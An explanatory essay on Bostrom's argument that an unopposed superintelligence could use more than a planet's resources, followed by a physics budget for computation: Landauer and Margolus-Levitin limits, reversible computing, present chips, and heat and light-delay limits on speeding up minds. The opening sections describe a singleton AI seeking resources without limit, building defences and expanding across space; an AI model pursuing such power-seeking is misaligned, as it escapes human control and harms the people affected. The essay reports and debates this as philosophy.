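# How a superintelligence could use more resources: faster thought, longer running time and more minds

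## What is being claimed, and in what terms?

Philosophers of artificial intelligence use "superintelligence" to mean a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known answer to how much energy, matter and time such a mind could use, and whether it would ever have enough. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that a superintelligence could easily find uses for more than a whole planet can supply, and he repeated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

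### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without competitors would stop at modest resources, with enough computers to run its own mind and some virtual reality. The supposition might seem to follow from why people acquire resources. Most people keep gathering them after they have what they need to live on. They use some of the surplus for comfort, but a great deal of it for social ends such as status, mates and influence. (Bostrom thinks it is less common to want money for altruistic or very expensive projects.) A superintelligence without competitors would have nobody to impress, so it would lack these social reasons to acquire more.

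His main reason is that a resource's value depends on what its owner has the technology to do with it. Mature technology could turn basic resources (time, space, matter, and free energy, meaning energy that can still do work) into almost anything a goal might call for, including living things. The superintelligence could use more computing power to run "at a greater speed and for a longer duration", or to create additional lives and civilizations, physical or simulated. It could use more matter for backup systems and perimeter defences. He concludes, "Such projects could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources." He adds that fetching the resources would take less and less effort, since one successful self-copying spacecraft could begin settling much of the observable universe.

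Of the uses on that list, faster thought, longer running time and more simulated minds all consume computation, so a single calculation can cover them. Backups, defences and additional physical lives don't fit into it. A backup is stored data, which takes up matter but needs little energy while nobody runs it. The amount of defence needed depends on the attacker, and a superintelligence without rivals has, by hypothesis, no known attacker on which to base an estimate. Additional physical lives require food and room for bodies, however few resources computers need.

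### Goals and rivals

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps the agent reach a further one. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which hardly anyone has a drive to fill in. People file them because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of most other things they want. He counts acquiring resources as an instrumental goal too, since resources are useful both to an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and to one that wants people to flourish. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a mind could be superintelligent and care only about pi.

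Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the term "singleton" for a world order without rivals. It has one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. That agency could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and many independent agents with their own aims could live under it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

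Bostrom's 2012 argument covers only a superintelligent agent with no serious opposition. He says expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to gather or use resources, or for a latecomer that finds others have already taken everything within reach. He admits that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations for a superintelligence unsure whether it has powerful rivals.

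### A budget for thought

One reason to count computation is the view, repeated in Anders Sandberg's study of very large computing systems, that everything intelligent beings do is information processing, including economic activity, art and emotion. If that is right, the physics of information processing limits any civilization, whatever its goals. The view may be too sweeping for creatures with bodies, but it is close to a truism for minds that run as software.

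The unit of computation is the operation, which is one elementary step. Energy calculations are simplest if we assume that each operation erases one bit, meaning it overwrites a single 0 or 1. A simulated mind is any mind that runs as software. An emulation is a simulated mind that copies a brain in enough detail to think and act as the original would.

Software need not keep pace with the clock on the wall. Subjective time is time as the running mind experiences it, and the speed-up is the number of seconds the mind experiences for each second on an outside clock. An emulation with a speed-up of 1,000 gets through a thousand years of thought while its builders live through one. (For a system that may experience nothing, subjective time can still stand for how far its thinking has advanced.) With these terms the whole budget fits on two lines:

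**total operations = number of minds × operations per subjective second × speed-up × clock time**

**energy = total operations × energy per operation**

Multiplying operations per subjective second by subjective seconds per clock second, and then by clock seconds, gives a total in operations. If the speed-up or the number of minds changes over time, one can calculate the operations for each period separately and add the results.

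Energy is easy to confuse with power, which is the rate at which energy flows. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Dividing the energy in the second line by the clock time gives the power the minds draw while they run.

We can illustrate how the uses differ with an imaginary mind that needs 100 operations for each second it experiences, at one joule per operation. Real figures are many powers of ten away from these, but the same proportions apply.

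| Case | Minds | Speed-up | Clock time | Experienced time, all minds | Energy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 10 s | 10 s | 1,000 J | 100 W |
| Same thoughts, faster | 1 | 10 | 1 s | 10 s | 1,000 J | 1,000 W |
| Longer | 1 | 1 | 100 s | 100 s | 10,000 J | 100 W |
| More minds | 10 | 1 | 10 s | 100 s | 10,000 J | 1,000 W |
| Faster, for the same clock time | 1 | 10 | 10 s | 100 s | 10,000 J | 1,000 W |

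An experienced second takes 100 joules in every row. Running the mind ten times faster multiplies its power use by ten, but a given train of thought still takes the same amount of energy. A faster mind therefore needs a stronger power supply, more hardware working at once and faster heat removal, but not a larger store of fuel. Running longer at the original speed requires more fuel but no more power. Ten minds running side by side need more power and more fuel.

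If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, total energy use depends on the total subjective time of all the minds, regardless of whether one mind lives that time quickly or slowly or ten minds share it. This holds in the last row too, where the fast mind uses ten times as much energy as the slow one in the same ten seconds but also has ten times as much experience. Bostrom's wording could lead a reader to add the uses together, but a superintelligence with a limited store of energy would have to trade them off. If it wanted only a long subjective life, it could get one by running fast or by running slowly for longer, using the same energy either way. Speed would be worth the extra hardware mainly when there was an external deadline.

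All this assumes that each operation uses a fixed amount of energy. If running faster raises that amount, or waiting for colder surroundings lowers it, the slow and fast versions of the same life no longer use the same total energy.

The equation also leaves out memory. Storing a mind so that it can run takes matter. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much memory minds would need in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, two decades before Bostrom's paper. He put a human brain at under a thousand trillion bits and allowed a thousand times as much again for a body and its surroundings. He then compared this with the number of atoms in the solar system, assuming that every few atoms could store one useful bit. A full account of what a superintelligence could use has to cover both energy and matter, because either could run out first.

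### Powers of ten and the Kardashev scale

The real quantities are too large to write out, so they are given as powers of ten. The exponent, the small raised number, counts the zeros, so 10^3 is a thousand and 10^12 is a trillion. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book, the resources of space could support at least about 10^85 operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^27 operations per life. If a life lasts a century, or about 3 × 10^9 seconds, that is about 3 × 10^17 operations per subjective second. This calculation runs the budget equation backwards, and it shows that the estimate of 10^58 lives depends on an assumed number of operations per subjective second.

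A difference of one in the exponent is easy to overlook, but it means a factor of ten. Estimates in this field often differ by several orders of magnitude.

The standard scale for power comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 sorted technological civilizations by how much energy they use each second, as a guide to what astronomers might detect. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, quotes the original figures, which convert to about 4 × 10^12 watts for Type I, 4 × 10^26 for Type II and 4 × 10^37 for Type III. A Type II civilization controls the output of its star, and a Type III civilization has energy on the scale of its galaxy.

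Kardashev based Type I on the level humanity had reached when he wrote, but the term's meaning has since changed. Later authors usually mean a civilization that uses all the power its planet receives from its star. *Starry Messages* (2010) puts this at 2 × 10^17 watts for the Earth, about 50,000 times Kardashev's figure. A writer who says "Type I" without giving a figure could mean either.

Carl Sagan filled in the steps between the types with a formula in which P is power in watts:

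**K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10**

The logarithm in the formula is the exponent when P is written as a power of ten, so each tenth of a point on the scale means ten times more power. Ćirković puts humanity in 2012 at 0.72, with a consumption of about 1.77 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches the top of the Earth's atmosphere at about 1.74 × 10^17 watts, nearly ten thousand times as much, which corresponds to 1.12. The Sun's whole output, more than two billion times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, corresponds to 2.06.

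Kardashev also calculated that, at a growth rate of one per cent a year, humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), a preprint that compares this growth curve with six decades of data on world energy production, finds that the two diverge substantially. The scale can still be used to measure a civilization's power use, because that doesn't depend on the growth forecast. A more serious limit is that it doesn't measure what the power achieves, which the preprint notes Kardashev and Sagan both recognised. Two civilizations at the same point on the scale could do vastly different amounts of thinking if one uses a millionth of the energy the other does for each operation.

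Bostrom gives no figure for "one planet's worth". It could mean an amount of power, the 10^17 watts or so of sunlight that the Earth intercepts, or a fixed stock, the planet's matter and whatever fuel it contains. Thinking faster takes more power, while running longer uses up more of the stock, so a project could exceed one limit while staying well within the other.

### Physics, motives and value

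Most of the passage is about what a superintelligence *could* do, which is a question of physics and engineering. The answer depends on how little energy an operation can use, how fast hardware can shed heat and how much matter is within reach. Calculation can settle a fair amount of this, but the argument also relies heavily on "mature technology" and on the assumption that minds can run as software.

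Whether a superintelligence *would* do any of it depends on its motives. Bostrom argues that more resources help with such a wide range of final goals that a singleton would probably seek them without limit. Others dispute the step from resources being useful to a superintelligence seeking them. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, raises five challenges to recent attempts to prove something like it. Figures for the output of a star don't bear on that dispute, because a mind may be able to use 10^26 watts without wanting to.

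The passage also does not claim that the result would be good. Bostrom sets normative questions aside in the paper because a system can be very powerful and still fail any moral test. Those questions become relevant again when resources are used to create new minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers machines with conscious experiences and desires, whose interests could matter for their own sake and who may not share the human limit on how much one individual can benefit from extra resources. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes the rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources beyond the Earth among the issues that institutions may have to face at short notice. If simulated minds feel nothing, the calculations in the budget stay the same, but the case for spending energy on those minds would have to rest on something other than their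 welfare.

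## What does a computation cost in energy and matter?

To use the budget equation, we need a figure for the energy per operation. Physical limits are a firmer starting point than figures from present chips, which change with every generation of hardware, and Bostrom's argument assumes technology far beyond those chips. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and a given amount of energy can drive only a limited number of operations per second. Neither limit rules out an operation that turns almost no energy into heat, provided the operation erases nothing and the machine runs slowly.

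### The Landauer limit

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must turn some minimum amount of energy into heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information. It is now called the Landauer limit.

Suppose a machine resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states of a closed system into one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must survive outside the cell, usually in the motion of nearby molecules. Because the reset halves the number of states the cell could be in, it must at least double the number that the surroundings could be in.

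Entropy counts those states on a logarithmic scale. If W is the number of possible microscopic states, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling W adds k ln 2. To add that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T, the machine has to give them an amount of heat equal to T times the increase:

**E = kT ln 2**

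The temperature is in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder machine can erase more bits per joule.

| Temperature | Least heat per erased bit | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| 10 K | 9.6 × 10^-23 J | 1.0 × 10^22 |
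| 3 K | 2.9 × 10^-23 J | 3.5 × 10^22 |

Running a computer cold saves energy overall only where the surroundings are already cold. An ideal refrigerator that moves heat from 3 K to surroundings at 300 K uses 99 joules of work for each joule it removes, so erasing a bit at 3 K takes as much energy in total as erasing it at 300 K. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, conclude that the most efficient way to cool a computer is to connect it to the coldest natural surroundings available. In the long run that means the cosmic background radiation, which is at about 3 K now and will get colder, so a civilization could save more energy by waiting. They add that a civilization could erase bits by using up some other ordered resource, such as a store of aligned particle spins, but making the store would presumably take work unless one already existed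 in nature.

Experiments support the Landauer limit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, built a one-bit memory from a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two neighbouring energy wells. They erased the bit by forcing the particle into one chosen well, and measured the heat released. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat levelled off at the limit. Faster erasure releases more heat, and *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) stresses that a machine only approaches the minimum when it erases very slowly. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a different test, in which experimenters moved electric charge across a resistor without erasing any known information. The heat released could be much less than kT ln 2, as Landauer's argument predicts.

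There is still disagreement about what the principle means. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that it follows from the second law of thermodynamics, so it cannot independently support that law. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, largely grants this but rejects the claim that the principle is false. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) poses a more awkward challenge for the energy budget, because its title places the unavoidable dissipation in measurement. (Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that sorts molecules and would break the second law if it could handle information without dissipating energy.) A machine that measures and erases in a repeating cycle would have to dissipate the same total either way. But if measurement always dissipated energy, machines that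 avoid erasure would save much less than their supporters expect. Bennett argues that physicists have worked out explicit mechanisms that measure without any unavoidable dissipation. The resistor experiment also favours his side, though it is a long way from a working computer.

### Energy and speed

The Landauer limit is about heat, but a separate limit governs how fast a physical system can change, and therefore how fast it can compute. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds to move from one state to another that a measurement could distinguish from the first with certainty. E is measured in joules from the system's lowest possible energy, and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The system can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes per second.

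The proof treats a quantum state as a sum of parts with different energies. Each part rotates like a clock hand, and parts with higher energy rotate faster. The system has reached a fully distinct state when the hands, weighted by their share in the sum, cancel out. Older bounds based on the spread of energies did not rule out that a system could get there faster by including a small part with enormous energy, while keeping its average energy E low. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out with the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for x ≥ 0. They applied it to the angle of each hand and took the weighted average. When the hands cancel, the averaged cosine and sine terms are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. So the time t cannot be shorter than h/4E.

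The rate of 4E/h is for a system that alternates between two states. A computer goes through something closer to a long sequence of different states, for which the maximum is 2E/h, or about 3 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule. Most systems will be slower still. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only highly constrained states reach the two-state bound, and that a system whose randomness gives some probability to every possible state never does.

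A computer needs this energy to flip a bit but can get it back afterwards, as Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe*. The limit is also very loose in everyday conditions. A gate holding 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, could flip about 1.7 × 10^13 times per second, thousands of times faster than present chips run.

At this limit, if a hundred gates share the energy that one gate had, each runs a hundred times slower. A given amount of energy therefore supports the same total number of operations per second, whether one fast mind performs them or many slow ones do.

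### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The best-known application of the speed limit is the "ultimate laptop" from Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). This one-kilogram, one-litre computer uses all its energy to compute, including the energy of its mass. By E = mc², that energy is 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so the limit of 4E/h is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

The memory of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer depends on how many different states its matter and energy can take. Lloyd estimated this number by treating the contents as pure radiation in equilibrium. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Each bit would flip about 10^19 times a second.

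Lloyd presents these numbers as upper limits and says there is no guarantee that anyone will reach them. To use all its memory, the laptop would have to turn its matter into energy, and its contents would look, in his words, "like a thermonuclear explosion". Nobody knows how to control matter in that state, let alone program it. Even a perfectly controlled design would make errors, and the machine would have to expel every wrong bit through its surface as heat. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless fewer than about one operation in 10^10 went wrong. At that error rate, 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's entire output, would flow through a one-litre box.

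He also considers a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each held one bit and flipped 10^15 times a second, about the rate that electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons allow, the machine would perform 10^40 operations per second. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem. Even with only 10^23 bits, reading through the memory at 10^12 bits per second would take more than 3,000 years. (Lloyd rounds this up to 10,000.)

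If each of those 10^40 operations erased one bit at 300 K, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than 160 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So a superintelligence would run out of power and cooling long before it reached the speed limit of its matter, unless it could compute while erasing almost no bits.

Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005) argue for a lower limit in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*. They reason that no clock can be perfectly accurate, because a more accurate clock has to be more massive, and too much mass in a small space collapses into a black hole. Imperfect timing causes errors in quantum operations, and the laptop can't correct them faster than light can carry information out of it. They conclude that the laptop could perform at most 10^47 operations per second if it spread its energy over many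 parallel operations, and 10^42 if it put all its energy into one operation at a time. These bounds depend on ideas about quantum gravity, for which there is no complete theory. They hardly affect the computer made of ordinary matter, which could still reach 10^40 operations per second by working in parallel.

A black hole is the most compact computer imaginable. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram black hole would have the same maximum speed as the laptop but only about 4 × 10^16 bits, and that it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, find that half of a black hole's energy is free energy, available for computing, but they doubt that anyone could program one. The number of operations in a black hole's lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, while its storage grows only with the square, so it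 soon runs out of room for the entropy that its errors create. By their formula, a one-kilogram hole could tolerate roughly one error in 10^15 operations, and larger holes would need even lower error rates. Reading the answer from the hole's radiation might also be hopelessly difficult. It would be unwise to include black hole computers in the budget, even for a superintelligence.

### Computing without erasing

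An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which. Most processors discard information this way, as much as one bit per gate in every clock cycle according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016). Reversible computing avoids the loss by using gates that can also run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. Two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only when the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Passing all three through the gate again returns the third bit to 0.

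But leftover results pile up, and clearing them would use the energy that the gates had saved. Charles Bennett published a solution in 1973. The computer stores every intermediate result, copies the final answer, and then runs its steps in reverse until the working memory is back where it started.

Suppose the task is to calculate 3 × 4 + 5. The machine writes 12 in a blank register and 17 in a second one, then copies the 17 into a third. Next it works backwards, subtracting 12 + 5 from the second register and then 3 × 4 from the first. Both now hold 0 and are blank again, but the machine has not erased them in Landauer's sense, because it could always work out exactly what they contained.

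The retracing roughly doubles the number of steps, and the intermediate results take up memory until the machine undoes them. Programmers can save memory by adding steps. Bennett says the reversible version of a program need not use much more time or memory than the original. So a superintelligence could save energy by using moderately more matter.

A computer that can retrace its steps still has to use some energy. It has to store its answer, and clearing N bits of memory to hold it takes at least N times kT ln 2. A mind that keeps forming lasting memories would use at least kT ln 2 for every bit of new storage. Correcting errors also takes energy, because a random bit flip is not part of the program and the machine can't undo it by retracing its steps. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a computer can put off using this energy by moving the faulty bit into spare memory, but it has to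 reset that memory before using it again. Making each bit larger or heavier, or running it colder, reduces the number of errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Reilly and Lloyd calculate that if each step of a computation has a small probability ε of going wrong, error correction has to remove about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy per step. With one error in 10^10 steps, that is about 3 × 10^-9 bits per step, so at best a reversible machine could use about 300 million times less energy than one that erases a bit at every step. However low the error rate, the energy needed still grows in proportion to the length of the computation. This estimate is a minimum because it leaves out the energy needed to run the correction itself. Bennett describes the study of what error correction requires in general as "in its infancy".

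Computing faster also takes more energy per step in the machines that Bennett calls Brownian. Heat makes their parts move randomly, and a weak force nudges them through the program in the right direction. The energy lost per step is proportional to that force, and it falls to zero only as the speed does. If speed rises in proportion to the force, a mind running ten times faster on such hardware would use ten times as much energy per thought and a hundred times as much power. Bennett also describes "ballistic" computers that coast at constant speed without losing energy, but they work only in complete isolation from heat and noise.

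When work can be split into parallel parts, using more matter to build more machines can make up for running them slowly. Ten machines at a tenth of the speed do as much as one at full speed, and if each draws a hundredth of the power, together they draw a tenth of the power of the single fast machine. A civilization with little energy but plenty of matter would therefore build a lot of slow hardware. This suits a large population of minds but doesn't help a single mind that needs to think quickly.

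### How far present chips are from the limit

NVIDIA launched Rubin, its latest data-centre processor for AI, in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, each processor can perform 50 × 10^15 floating-point operations per second when running AI models and 35 × 10^15 when training them. Each operation adds or multiplies two four-bit numbers.

NVIDIA also gives figures for a complete 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of the processors. Its peak for training is 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule. The figure for running models is higher, at 2 × 10^13 operations per joule, but Lockwood, in online notes on the hardware, assumes that it is "sparse", meaning that it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Both are NVIDIA's own peak figures, and real workloads will perform fewer operations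 per joule.

The limit at 300 K is 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule, about 25 million times the training figure. That ratio overstates how far chips have to go, because one floating-point operation involves many operations on single bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts about 300 transistors in a simple circuit for multiplying two four-bit numbers. Typically about a tenth of them switch in any one cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. Allowing for control circuits and other overheads, the paper puts the upper end at 3,000. If every switch erases one bit, the ratio falls to between 8,000 and 800,000. Reilly and Lloyd separately give about 10^-16 joules for each operation of a modern transistor, which is about 35,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit and falls inside that range.

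Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. A bit keeps its value because an energy barrier separates its two states, but heat sometimes pushes it over the barrier. The chance of this falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so a chip needs a barrier well above the minimum to store data reliably. Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit for this. (Their figure for the limit, 4 × 10^-21 joules, leaves out the factor of ln 2, but the difference is far smaller than their other uncertainties.) A chip also uses energy to charge and discharge the wires that carry information, and in modern processors this probably takes more energy than the transistors themselves.

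Combining these costs, Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips, the kind used today, will reach at most about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 340 times the Rubin figure. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction. The efficiency of graphics processors has lately doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in a little over twenty years. The limit doesn't apply to reversible circuits, optical connections or other departures from today's designs. Engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones, but Ho and colleagues say the approach is very hard to carry out in digital CMOS.

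| Hardware or limit | What counts as one operation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 chip, 2023 estimate | 16-bit arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| NVIDIA Rubin site, 2026 | 4-bit arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Estimated CMOS ceiling | 4-bit arithmetic | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | one bit erased | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Landauer limit at 3 K | one bit erased | 3.5 × 10^22 |

Much of the apparent progress between the two NVIDIA rows comes from using numbers with fewer bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, the Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, hardly more than the older H100, although the site's power presumably also runs equipment other than the chips.

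Bostrom's estimate of emulated lives implied about 3 × 10^17 operations per subjective second. If each of those took one four-bit operation on Rubin hardware, a mind running at normal speed would draw about 21 kilowatts, more than 200 times the roughly 100 watts a human body uses. At the Landauer limit, with one bit erased per operation at room temperature, it would draw less than a thousandth of a watt.

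## How much faster could a mind be made to run?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. The case for such a mind starts with the fact that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A mind sped up a million times would do a year of thinking in 32 seconds and more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

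A computer's switching speed overstates how fast an emulated mind could think, because imitating a single neuron may take thousands of switching steps. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagined a society of brain emulations, and his chapter *Scales* estimates how fast they could run. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. If a program could work out when a neuron fires in 10,000 switching cycles, the emulation would run a million times faster than the brain. Hanson thinks 10,000 cycles leave room for quite a complex program, provided energy and cooling are cheap. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the 10,000 figure is a guess about software.

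### Faster parts and more parts

Engineers can speed up a program by giving each processor a faster clock or by splitting the work among more processors. A faster clock shortens every step, but extra processors help only with steps that don't have to wait for each other's results.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out the consequence in 1967. If a fraction f of the work can be shared among N processors and the rest has to be done in sequence, then

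**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)**

Suppose a job needs 100 hours on one processor, including five hours of steps that must follow one another. Ten processors cut the other 95 hours to 9.5, so the job takes 14.5 hours and runs 6.9 times faster. A hundred processors make it 16.8 times faster, and a thousand make it 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the sequential steps still take five hours. Doubling the clock speed of all thousand processors would halve those five hours too, making the job 39 times faster than it was on the original processor.

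Brains suit parallel hardware because billions of neurons work at once, and a builder could give each simulated neuron its own processor. But a neuron's state in the next millisecond depends on its state in this one, so the simulation has to compute these steps in order. Once the work within each step is fully divided among processors, only faster circuits can speed up the simulation. Today's language models have a similar limit, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on the ones before it.

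Amdahl's law also covers anything a fast mind has to wait for. Suppose a research project takes human scientists ten months, of which nine are thinking and one is an experiment that can't be sped up. A mind running a million times faster would do the thinking in 24 seconds, but the experiment would still take a month, so the project would finish only ten times sooner. That month would feel like 83,000 years to the mind. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might partly avoid such waits by living in virtual reality or using a tiny body, since small things move and respond more quickly. Hanson calculates that an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall.

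### Light delay and the size of a mind

No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second (c). For a fast mind, the wait for a signal seems longer in proportion to its speed-up:

**felt delay = speed-up × distance / c**

| Signal crosses | Clock time | Felt delay at 1,000× | Felt delay at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's diameter | 0.042 s | 42 s | 12 hours |
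| Earth to Moon | 1.3 s | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| Earth to Sun | 8.3 minutes | 6 days | 16 years |

These are one-way delays, so a reply takes twice as long. Hanson estimates that two emulations with a speed-up of 1,000 must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality. At that distance, a question and its answer together take a tenth of a second of subjective time to travel. With a speed-up of a million, the distance shrinks to 15 metres.

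The same limit applies inside a single mind. If a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross a brain, it must cross a mind running a million times faster in 10 billionths of a second, in which light travels 3 metres. The machine could be at most about 3 metres across, or half that if its signals travel at half the speed of light, as they typically do on circuit boards. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, allowed a human-like mind at normal speed to spread over 30,000 kilometres, which would scale down to 30 metres at a million-fold speed-up. His figure is ten times larger because he used the time in which a mind acts as a whole, roughly a tenth of a second or more, instead of the time a signal takes to cross the brain.

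Storage would fit easily into 3 metres. Sandberg cites the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's estimate that molecular memory could hold about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, the 10^15 bits that Moravec estimates for a human brain would fit into a cube less than a tenth of a millimetre wide.

### Getting the heat out

Heat is a harder constraint than storage. If the energy per operation is fixed, a mind running ten times faster produces ten times as much heat. Its maximum diameter is a tenth as large, so its surface area is a hundredth as large, and each square metre must shed a thousand times as much heat. For a mind at its maximum size, the heat per square metre rises with the cube of the speed-up.

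We can turn this into a speed limit by assuming that a mind needs 3 × 10^17 operations per subjective second, the figure implied by Bostrom's estimate of emulated lives. Suppose the machine is a sphere in deep space that cools only by radiating from its surface, which at 300 K emits about 460 watts per square metre. Suppose also that the sphere can be up to 3 metres across at a million-fold speed-up, and proportionally larger at lower speeds.

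| Hardware | Power at normal speed | Highest speed-up | Diameter | Power at that speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin site, 2026 | 21 kW | 8,500 | 350 m | 180 MW |
| Estimated ceiling for CMOS chips | 64 W | 59,000 | 51 m | 3.8 MW |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 0.0009 W | 2.5 million | 1.2 m | 2.1 kW |

The table only accounts for heat. A Rubin-based machine might fail for other reasons, such as the steps that its chips have to take in sequence. But hardware with today's efficiency could shed the heat of a mind running thousands of times faster than a human. Better efficiency would add relatively little speed after that, because the highest possible speed-up grows with the cube root of efficiency. Hardware at the Landauer limit is about 25 million times as efficient as the Rubin site, but its highest speed-up is only about 290 times greater.

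A hotter machine can run faster. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, while the Landauer limit rises only in proportion to it, so the highest speed-up for ideal hardware is proportional to temperature. At 3,000 K, the speed-up would be about 25 million. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg takes 3,600 K as the temperature above which molecular matter melts. At that temperature, a sphere that produced 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres, while one with the power density of a human brain could have a radius of up to 2 kilometres.

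Pumped coolant can carry heat to radiators much larger than the machine itself. At a million-fold speed-up, a mind on Rubin-level hardware would draw 21 gigawatts. Removing that heat would take about 100 cubic metres of water per second, the flow of a fair-sized river, passing through a 3-metre machine and warming by 50 degrees. Chips at the estimated CMOS ceiling would need only 0.3 cubic metres per second, so a million-fold speed-up looks possible without hardware near the Landauer limit, if engineers can fit the pipes into the machine.

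Cooling pipes take up room, though, and spread the processors further apart. Sandberg considers a one-kilometre machine built from a proposed type of very small electronic component. At full speed, processors could fill less than one per cent of its volume, and cooling would take up the rest. At 3 per cent of full speed, its heat output would fall a thousandfold and processors could fill 86 per cent of the volume.

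According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". On the heat calculation, a speed-up of tens of thousands looks easily feasible, and one of millions looks possible. A billion-fold speed-up looks much harder for a mind that needs as much internal communication as a human brain. Such a mind would have to fit within 3 millimetres. Even at the Landauer limit for 300 K, it would produce 870 kilowatts of heat, and its surface would have to shed almost 500 times as much heat per square millimetre as the Sun's. Reversible computing could reduce the number of erased bits, but Brownian machines use more energy per step the faster they run. A mind that needed fewer operations, or less communication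 between its parts, could run faster than these figures allow.

### Minds larger than a planet

A superintelligence might accept long signal delays in exchange for more hardware. Sandberg describes this trade with a ratio, S, which is the time a signal takes to cross a system divided by the time one of its elements takes to complete a step. In a human brain S is about 1, so a signal can cross the brain in roughly the time an element takes to complete one step. In a system with a large S, each element completes many steps before a signal from the far side reaches it.

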